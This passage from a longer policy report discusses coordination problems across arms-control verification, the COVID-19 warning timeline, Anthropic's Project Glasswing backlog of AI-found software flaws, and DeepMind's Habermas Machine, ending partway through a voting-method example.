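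Deterrence explains the absence of nuclear war better than it explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. If the bomb protects its owner, more governments should want one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one reason. American protection also made a bomb less necessary for West Germany and Japan, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty's contribution was inspections, which made it safer for a country to go without nuclear weapons because it could see that its neighbours were doing the same. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then checked its account of what it had done.

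The sceptic has a better case on chemical weapons. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, and generals had long regarded gas as unreliable. Still, the United States might not have finished destroying its stockpile if it had been unable to confirm that Russia was destroying its own.

Luck is hardest to dismiss as an explanation for the absence of nuclear war. If the risk of one had been 1 per cent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would still have been about 10 per cent. The absence of nuclear war therefore cannot show that the arrangements were safe. Luck explains much less about the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, which took deliberate work by several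 governments over decades.

The Soviet Union is the most useful comparison because it faced the same rival and the same deterrent in every field. It mostly kept to its treaties with the United States, which limited missiles and radars that satellites could observe. American satellites spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and after years of pressure the Soviet government admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. But it cheated on a vast scale for nearly two decades in biological weapons, where nobody could check compliance.

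The technology accounts for part of this difference, because a radar the size of a large building is easier to see than the contents of a laboratory. But on-site access could have made up for some of the difficulty. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Although their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and obstructed them during the visit, the experts left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme.

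## COVID-19: early warning without early action

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed clusters of patients with an unusual pneumonia. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, learned of the outbreak on 31 December, a day after Wuhan alerted its hospitals. Yet many governments took no strong measures until March 2020. The pandemic killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times article *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026).

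The Soviet biological weapons programme grew for years because outsiders could not see it. With COVID-19, outsiders knew of the danger almost at once, so it is a good case for judging how much an early warning helps by itself. Software helped spread the warning, though popular accounts tend to overstate its role.

### Who raised the alarm

On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause linked to a seafood market. The notices leaked online the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned his former classmates in a chat group, and the authorities summoned him for questioning a few hours later. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a reporter phoned the commission's hotline the next morning to check the story, and the business site Finance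 Sina published it.

Three monitoring services outside China soon passed on the news. ProMED, founded in 1994, is a volunteer-led network of disease experts who collect and edit outbreak reports. HealthMap, which Boston Children's Hospital launched in 2006, automatically searches online news for the names of diseases and symptoms. BlueDot, a Toronto company, used software that scanned more than 100,000 articles a day in 65 languages, according to CTV News' *How a Canadian company spotted the coronavirus outbreak before health officials*. Its staff reviewed the results before alerting clients.

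Most accounts report these alerts in North American time, but their order is clearer in Wuhan time, which is 13 hours ahead of Boston and Toronto.

| Wuhan time, 31 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 a.m. | In New York, a ProMED editor begins work on an alert |
| Morning | Finance Sina publishes its story |
| 12:12 p.m. | HealthMap's software sends an alert |
| 12:59 p.m. | ProMED publishes a machine translation of the Finance Sina story |
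| Afternoon | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases |
| About 11 p.m. | BlueDot's software finds a Chinese article about 27 cases |

HealthMap therefore beat ProMED by less than an hour. But ProMED editor Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist, had started work about four hours before HealthMap's alert, after a contact emailed her a link to a Chinese forum post about the notice. The Associated Press' *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans* reports that HealthMap rated the seriousness of its alert at only 3 out of 5, and that its researchers took days to recognise how important it was.

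BlueDot's software found an article about the outbreak several hours after Wuhan's officials had announced it, and the article's figure of 27 cases suggests that it was based on their announcement. CTV News credits the company with a lead of nearly a week over the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That lead is the gap between BlueDot's private message to its clients and the two agencies' public notices. WHO headquarters had already seen the ProMED post on 31 December and told its office in China to ask the government about it. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring*, a review from 2026, still puts BlueDot a week ahead of the official alerts.

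That day, software searched far more news than people could read, translated the Finance Sina story, and brought ProMED's post to the WHO's attention through the agency's own monitoring system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). But it could find the outbreak only because doctors had recognised it, officials had written about it, and somebody had leaked the notices.

Valentin, Mercier and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*, compared ProMED and HealthMap with PADI-web, a French system that monitors news about animal diseases. They rank ProMED first because they date its report to 30 December and HealthMap's to 31 December, a difference that may be due to time zones. They attribute ProMED's lead to its local experts, whom the automated systems lacked. Until 8 January, words such as "mystery" and "unexplained" made up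 29 per cent of the terms that news articles used for the illness, so they suggest adding such words to searches for known diseases.

### From the alert to the emergency declaration

The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January. It alerted all governments on 5 January. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people, and on 23 January the government locked down Wuhan.

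A committee of outside experts met on 22 and 23 January to advise the WHO on whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, the strongest alert its director-general could issue. The members disagreed. They met again on 30 January, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency that day. These dates come mostly from *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's report on a review that the WHO's member states had requested.

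They allow a rough measurement of the delay at each of the six steps of coordination.

| Step | Period measured | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | First known symptoms (1 December) to Wuhan's notices (30 December) | 29 |
| Share the information | Wuhan's notices to confirmation that the virus spread between people (20 January) | 21 |
| Agree on a response | Confirmation to the WHO's declaration (30 January) | 10 |
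| Commit to it | No government made a binding promise | – |
| Check compliance | There were no promises to check | – |
| Act | Declaration to the day the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic (11 March) | 41 |

The last step was the slowest, at 41 days. That includes the time national governments spent deciding for themselves what to do, since the WHO's recommendations did not bind them. The end date is approximate because governments acted at different times, but the Independent Panel found that a "strikingly large number" of countries took concerted action only in March.

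The 29 days before Wuhan's notices look long partly because of hindsight. A single case of pneumonia does not indicate an outbreak, and doctors recognised the clusters in the last two weeks of December. Software that reads the news could not have found the outbreak before anyone wrote about it, so earlier detection would have required data from inside hospitals. For example, doctors in Wuhan had sent samples for sequencing, and the results pointed to a virus like the one that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic.

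For most of the 21 days of sharing, governments knew about the outbreak but not whether the virus passed easily between people. The WHO had mentioned that it might. The Independent Panel thinks the WHO could also have told countries to assume that the virus did, until evidence showed otherwise, as a precaution with any new respiratory virus. If the WHO had said this in its alert of 5 January, governments would have had the warning 15 days sooner without any new technology.

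Politics probably caused some of the delay too. Wuhan's authorities questioned a doctor for warning his friends. The WHO needed China's consent to send a team to the city, and the team arrived 17 days after the request for verification. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reports that Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in health law, criticised the panel for failing to "call out bad actors like China". A better search program does little to make reluctant officials share what they know.

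Reported cases outside China rose from about 98 on 30 January to roughly 37,000 on 11 March, so they doubled about every 4.8 days. If cases double every *D* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*D*).

| Delay | Cases multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 47 minutes (HealthMap's lead over ProMED) | 1.005 |
| 8 days (between the committee's first meeting and the declaration) | about 3 |
| 41 days (from the declaration to 11 March) | about 380 |

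Wider testing accounts for part of the rise, so these figures are only a guide. They also apply only if governments would have used any time they gained. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, but it acknowledges that even the declaration on 30 January prompted little preparation.

### Governments that acted early

Taiwan is not a member of the WHO, so it had no better access to the organization than other governments did. Its health officials saw the news reports on 31 December and emailed the WHO to ask for more information. The same day they began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. In mid-January they sent two doctors to Wuhan, and on 20 January, a day before Taiwan's first confirmed case, the government activated a central epidemic command. It stopped exports of surgical masks on 24 January and soon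 rationed them at home. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed seven of Taiwan's more than 23 million people.

South Korea and the United States confirmed their first cases within a day of each other, around 20 January 2020. A week later South Korean officials promised test manufacturers quick approval, and they approved the first test on 4 February. The United States sent out faulty test kits and did not let most laboratories use their own tests until the end of February. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. COVID-19 killed about 900 people in South Korea that year and about 350,000 in the United States, which has a little over six times the population.

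Past outbreaks explain much of the difference. Taiwan's government set up a permanent command centre in 2004, the year after SARS hit. South Korea changed its rules on emergency tests after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. Each government had decided in advance who would take charge or which rules it would waive, so it could decide faster when the new virus arrived, which reduced the danger. The Independent Panel likewise found that national responses worked best where it was clear who had the authority to decide.

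This comparison has limits. Taiwan is an island and could screen arrivals more easily than most countries, though Britain is also an island and did not lock down until 23 March. The panel studied 28 countries and chose many of them for having the best or worst death rates, which makes it easy to find differences that fit the outcome. It also concluded that the pandemic had been preventable. Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) notes that the panel's evidence was the low death tolls in several countries that acted right after the declaration. Those countries protected their own people, but the virus would have kept spreading unless nearly all the others had done the same.

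### Whether the warnings were too weak

One defense of the slower governments is that the early warnings gave them little reason to act, which is fair for the first alerts. BlueDot's founder, Kamran Khan, told The National's *Coronavirus* that his company "didn't know it was going to turn into a global outbreak". The Associated Press compares automated disease alerts to car alarms, which go off easily and people sometimes ignore. On this view, a more reliable AI forecast might have sped up governments' decisions as well as the detection of the outbreak.

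By 30 January, however, the evidence was much stronger. China had reported 170 deaths and locked down a city of 11 million people, and the virus had reached 18 other countries. The committee that advised the WHO said countries could still interrupt the spread with strong measures. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It says many governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed cheaper than acting while they were unsure how bad the disease would be.

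In a simple model, early action costs *C*, a pandemic would cost *L*, and early action would avert a share *r* of that loss. Acting early is worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic is greater than *C*/(*rL*). With invented figures of $100 billion for *C*, $10 trillion for *L* and one half for *r*, the threshold is 2 per cent, so even a fairly weak warning would justify acting.

A national leader may count much less of the benefit. Voters notice closed borders and shops at once but give little credit for a pandemic that never arrives, and much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. If the leader counts a tenth of the benefit, the threshold for acting rises to 20 per cent. A forecast that raised the estimated risk from 10 to 30 per cent would then change the decision. Better forecasts could save time, but how strong a warning leaders need depends on who bears the losses from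 a false alarm. If governments agreed in advance to compensate workers and businesses for early closures, leaders might act on weaker evidence.

Leaders would also have to trust the forecast. COVID-19 was the sixth emergency the WHO had declared since 2009, and none of the previous five had led rich countries to shut down their economies. Swine flu, the first, proved milder than many experts had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. Severe pandemics are so rare that an AI system would have few past cases to learn from and few chances to build a track record.

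Forecasts of where the virus would spread were better. BlueDot's analysis of airline data, published on 14 January, put Tokyo, Seoul, Hong Kong and Taipei among the cities at highest risk, and all four soon had cases. But a government can know where a virus will arrive without knowing how deadly it will be or how much to spend on stopping it.

### AI in disease monitoring since 2020

The WHO launched a new version of EIOS in Berlin on 13 October 2025. More than 110 member states use the system, and the upgrade added AI functions and new data sources, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*, a 2025 review, explains that EIOS uses machine learning to collect and classify reports. Some of its models detect telltale word sequences, and others are language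 models that also use context.

There is little public evidence on whether these additions speed up detection or reduce false alarms. The clearest figures are older. In a 2019 paper, BlueDot's researchers tested software on 37 outbreaks that the WHO had identified. Online media had covered 33 of them, and the software flagged 31. University of Toronto Magazine's *A Sentinel for Global Health* reports that the software found those outbreaks an average of 43 days before the official announcement.

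That average measures the lead over the WHO's announcements, which often come after weeks of checking. There was no comparable lead with COVID-19, because the city announced the outbreak within hours of the first news story. A high detection rate also doesn't measure how often the software raises false alarms. A program that flagged every report of pneumonia would miss few outbreaks, but it would raise too many false alarms for its alerts to be useful to the people reading them.

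At the same event in Berlin, the WHO unveiled a prototype simulator meant to support decisions during a pandemic (WHO's *Launch of EIOS v.2 and the Pandemic Simulator Prototype* (2025)). Deciding how to respond was the step that took longest in 2020. A minister could use such a tool to compare the likely results of closing schools now or in two weeks, although its estimates would depend on guesses about the new disease.

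### New rules and an unfinished annex

The International Health Regulations set the rules for reporting outbreaks and declaring emergencies. In 2020 they did not contain the word "pandemic", and many governments seem not to have realised that the WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January was the strongest warning available. In 2024 countries agreed amendments that add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The WHO can declare one if a disease is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. The amendments came into force for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected them, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

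The higher alert level should make the alarm harder to misunderstand, but governments can still choose to wait because the WHO's recommendations are only advice.

In May 2025 the WHO's members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement. To get it passed, they postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from studying them. Wealthier countries want scientists everywhere to have quick and easy access to data on new pathogens. Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and they want a guarantee of vaccines and medicines in return for their data. Some propose a closed database whose users would sign contracts with the WHO, as KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains.

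A country that shares a virus sample gives up its bargaining power at once, but any vaccine arrives months later, so the country has to rely on a promise that it will get doses. Contracts would make that promise more credible. They could also slow research if scientists had to wait for access to the virus or its genome. The open release of the genome in January 2020 was one reason COVID-19 vaccines came so quickly. AI could help check whether companies had delivered what they promised, but governments would first have to agree on what companies owe.

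Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. In September they were still discussing basic matters such as which pathogens the annex should cover. Some delegates thought the stakes were too high to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for poorer countries. As in the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention, progress on parts of the text has no legal effect until members accept the whole.

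A ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March, aiming to finish by May 2027. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and sixty must ratify it before it takes effect.

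## Project Glasswing: AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that uses AI to find security flaws in widely used software so that its owners can fix them before attackers exploit them. The partners, which include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not yet think it could safely release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software.

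Within weeks of starting Project Glasswing, Anthropic found that progress no longer depended on how fast people could find software flaws, but on how fast they could check, report and patch them. The hypothetical health agency had the same bottleneck, but here there are real figures. The bottleneck appeared even though a software flaw should be easier to deal with than COVID-19, when governments had an early warning and took weeks to decide how to respond. The repair is often a few lines of code, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and no treaty has to come into force first.

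### One flaw from discovery to installation

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. One of the project's examples is a flaw in wolfSSL, ready-made code that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. When a device connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate meant to prove the site's identity. Mythos Preview found a mistake in how wolfSSL checked these certificates and built a working attack that could forge certificates. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers.

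A finding like this starts as a candidate, a possible flaw that the model has flagged but no one has yet confirmed. Anthropic passes many candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, judges how severe it is, and writes a private report for the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes to its official code. The maintainers write a patch, test it and release a new version. wolfSSL's maintainers had done this by 22 May. Anthropic normally publishes a flaw after 90 days or, if maintainers patch it sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

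A patch protects nobody until people install it. With a package such as wolfSSL, a device maker may have to build the new version into its own software and then get its customers to update. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so releasing a patch can briefly increase the risk to people who still have the old version.

This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's claims, so the company keeps a public disclosure ledger with a coded fingerprint, or hash, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it computes each hash from a description of the flaw, and that anyone who later sees the description can repeat the calculation. Changing a single letter of the description would produce a different hash. Outsiders can therefore confirm that Anthropic did not rewrite a description afterwards,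 but they can't tell from the ledger whether the flaw was dangerous.

### Counting the repairs

Anthropic has also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Many of these projects depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) shared the first totals with a security mailing list in May, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

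| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

In November, VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, published a much lower figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The researcher Patrick Garrity divided 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings to get 0.6 per cent, which he called "a staggering failure".

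The 217 are the entries that Anthropic had marked as fixed in its ledger, but its dashboard counted 629 patched flaws on the same day. Roughly three-quarters of the 37,966 findings were candidates that nobody had reviewed or passed on to maintainers, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. The ledger's count is equal to 4.3 per cent of the 5,087 reported flaws, and the dashboard's is equal to 12.4 per cent.

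The two counts already differed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Garrity suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. Another possible reason is that Anthropic keeps most details of a flaw out of the ledger until it is ready to publish them. Between September and November the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208, so the trend depends heavily on which count is right.

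By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 of them, or 94.2 per cent, to be real flaws. But only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after such a review. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers asked for them. Dividing the 629 patches by the 6,009 validated flaws would be misleading, because some of the patches probably fixed flaws that no firm had reviewed, and many of the validated flaws had not yet been reported.

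The true number of repairs is probably higher than 629. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to search their code for the change. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that partner firms fix in their own products. Some reports need no repair because they are wrong or describe a problem the maintainers already know about.

Maintainers are patching more flaws but falling further behind. In the 164 days between the two dates in the table, reported flaws rose by 3,491 and patches by 532, or about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. If reports stopped and patching continued at the same pace, clearing the backlog would take almost four years. If reports continued at the same pace, the backlog would grow by about 15 flaws a day even if maintainers patched twice as many.

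Listing these flaws does not by itself create a new danger, because they already existed. But other people are finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Linux founder Linus Torvalds said in May that researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same problems, and that this had made the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Attackers with similar tools could presumably find these flaws too.

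### Companies that control their own code

Several companies used the same model on code that their own employees maintain, and they seem to have fixed the flaws much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put over five times its usual number of patches into one release.

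Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with 3 a day for the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic says this is largely because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need volunteers and a coordinated disclosure.

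In a company, the same management receives the report of a flaw, owns the code and pays the engineers, so it can tell them to put other work aside. A flaw in open-source software passes between people and organisations that cannot give each other orders. Anthropic finds it, a security firm checks it, a volunteer repairs it, and thousands of other organisations have to install the fix. The volunteer does most of the work, while most of the benefit goes to users who pay nothing. The same flaw is less dangerous in a company's code because it stays unpatched for less time.

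Some of the gap has other causes. Anthropic does not give the total number of flaws Claude Security found, so the share its customers repaired is unknown. For Cloudflare, another partner, it reports 2,000 bugs found but not how many the company fixed. Companies that bought a scanner or joined the project had presumably also set aside staff to deal with the results. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla pays people to maintain it. Paid staff with clear authority therefore seem to matter more than whether the code is public.

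However, authority does not help much without staff. US federal agencies have binding deadlines for patching flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and the list of these flaws now has more than 1,600 entries. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that agencies are missing those deadlines (*US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*).

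### The curl review and the burden of checking

Critics say that Anthropic overstates how serious its findings are and leaves maintainers to sort them out. Much of their evidence comes from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because worthless AI-generated reports were flooding the project.

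Mythos Preview's first scan of curl, in May, produced five supposed vulnerabilities. Only one was real, and it was of low severity. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing". But curl is an unusually hard target. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes a note from the scan that describes curl as one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind.

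In October Anthropic began a free service called OSS Scanner, which sends findings to maintainers who sign up for it, with no human review. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this because it had collected more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months but checked only about 6,000 by hand, and because several maintainers had asked to see everything without waiting. It had already sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to those who wanted them. Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting those, which helps explain why the November total for direct reports was only 3,225.

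curl joined the service, and on 5 November its maintainers received 45 reports in one email. VulnCheck's analysis of 9 November covered 34 of them. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final result for all 45. Five were security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

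Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The curl project had also recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. He was glad to learn of the bugs, although no user had ever run into them, but said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

Anthropic's own test of the scanner had a much better result. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers assessed 97 findings from 48 projects. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other reports or known problems, and one was invalid. That test covered only findings rated high or critical, while the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 reports low and the other medium. Also, maintainers rather than outside testers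 assessed the curl reports.

Maintainers often rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity found that, among the ledger entries that had both ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that high. The security firms that Anthropic hired agree with Claude far more often, and gave exactly the same rating in 88 per cent of 1,868 cases. A maintainer may know better than an outsider whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice.

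Garrity also reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence that the flaws were trivial, because the project is meant to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them.

Some maintainers are much more positive than Stenberg. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, another widely used encryption package, told Help Net Security that AI reports were "appalling" 18 months earlier but that Anthropic's are as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He particularly values reports that include a working attack, which lets an engineer confirm the flaw at once. Better reports still take time to read, and OpenSSL's security inbox has gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

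Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report. OSS Scanner removes that limit for Anthropic by having maintainers do the checking. If each report takes an hour to check and 94 per cent describe real vulnerabilities, a maintainer spends just over an hour for each real one. At curl's rate of 11 per cent, the maintainer would spend about nine hours, although some of that time would also turn up bugs worth fixing. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports, so it offers less to the projects that are furthest behind.

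### Gold Eagle and the industry clearinghouses

The US government responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced it on 14 July, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, launched its software in August. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that reports that pass screening become cases in CISA's existing disclosure system.

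Removing duplicates should help with the problem that Torvalds described. But participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them. Experts who spoke to Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first. Krell objects that "coordination does not create the engineers" who have to install the fixes.

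IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Many businesses run old versions of programs and cannot easily upgrade to the newest ones. When a customer reports a flaw in the version it uses, Red Hat writes a patch for that version, checks with the original project that the fix is sound, and delivers a finished copy for the customer to install. This could speed up both repair and installation, but at first only the founding partners could use the full service.

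Athena, which the software company Chainguard unveiled in June, pools flaws its members have found with AI. Chainguard repairs the affected programs privately and gives members the new versions before the flaws become public. In early July its chief executive said that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, though that figure does not show how many had been repaired.

The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June to serve the original open-source projects. It plans to give them a shared team of security specialists and one standard procedure for private reports, and to bring together findings from other programmes, including Red Hat's and Chainguard's. Anthropic and OpenAI are partners.

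Lightwell and Athena make paid staff responsible for repairs, much as Mozilla does. Their customers and members are protected first, while everyone else must wait until a fix reaches the original project.

The rate of repairs on Anthropic's dashboard has not yet risen much since these programmes began. It was about three a day between May and early September, and three to four a day from then until November. This is only a rough test of the clearinghouses, since the dashboard covers one company's findings and a programme that started in the summer may need longer to have an effect.

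### AI-written patches and other ways to speed up repair

AI can write patches as well as find flaws. At curl, a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Even so, curl's maintainers received an email describing 41 real problems on 5 November and had dealt with 30 of them by 21 November. Stenberg works on curl full-time, which many maintainers cannot do. The project can also change its release schedule. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that in October the project brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw, and included fixes for 21 others.

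The 2,100 flaws that companies patched with Claude Security are a more encouraging sign, but Anthropic did not compare those companies with similar ones that lacked the tool. According to SecurityWeek, a person has to approve each fix before it goes into use. The dangerous suggestion in the curl report is a good reason to keep that rule, even though it limits how much time AI-written patches can save.

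In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, including work on patching and automating it (TNW, 2026). The credits can reduce the work of writing and testing a patch, but they do not pay a maintainer's salary.

Anthropic will also give maintainers less time. From 1 January 2027, it will normally publish high and critical flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. In May it said that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which seems to fit the new limit. But that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched, and several maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. Earlier publication lets other organisations protect themselves sooner, but exposes users of any project that misses the deadline. Anthropic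 says it may allow 14 more days when maintainers are making progress, and will try to agree on a pace with them before sending many findings.

A different approach makes flaws harder to reach, so that fewer need urgent repair. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects, including OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers. Strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental OpenSSH code even though the feature was switched off by default. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the developers responded with a new version in which about a fifth of the code can't be reached without logging in. This made even undiscovered flaws in that code harder to attack.

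## The Habermas Machine: AI that drafts common ground

Nearly everyone wants a security flaw repaired, so the difficulty in Project Glasswing was finding people to do the work. Many other responses stall earlier, at the third of the six steps, because people disagree about what to do. Google DeepMind built an AI system called the Habermas Machine to help with that step. It reads the opinions of people who disagree about a political question and writes a statement that as many of them as possible will endorse. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

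Forethought's idea of fast facilitation is very similar, but is meant for groups of up to 300. The Habermas Machine experiments are therefore some of the best evidence on whether such a tool would work.

### From opinions to a group statement

Some mediators meet each side in private before they propose anything, a method known as caucus mediation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in the journal *Science* in 2024, had their system do the same. The participants, usually five to a group, never talk to each other. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

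1. Each participant gets five minutes to write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and the software holds a simulated election with those predicted rankings.
4. The participants see several statements that won such elections and rank them. The software counts these real votes by the same rule.
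5. Each participant writes a private criticism of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the group ranks those, and everyone finally chooses between the best first draft and the best revision.

According to *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong post that draws on the paper's technical supplement, the first model writes 16 candidates for each simulated election, and the group sees four winners. Both models are retrained versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model.

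The second model scores each candidate statement for each person, based on that person's written opinion. If two statements have scores *a* and *b*, the model estimates the chance that the person prefers the first as 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. DeepMind trained this model on rankings by earlier participants. It predicted people's rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model with no special training for the task.

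### How the election picks a winner

The system uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Suppose five people discuss the voting age and the first model has written four candidates. "Lower" would reduce the age to 16 in all elections, and "Lower, reworded" makes the same proposal in different words. "Local first" would begin with local elections, and "Keep" would leave the age at 18. These are invented rankings:

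| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lower | Lower, reworded | Local first | Keep |
| Ben | Lower, reworded | Lower | Local first | Keep |
| Cara | Local first | Lower | Lower, reworded | Keep |
| Dev | Keep | Local first | Lower | Lower, reworded |
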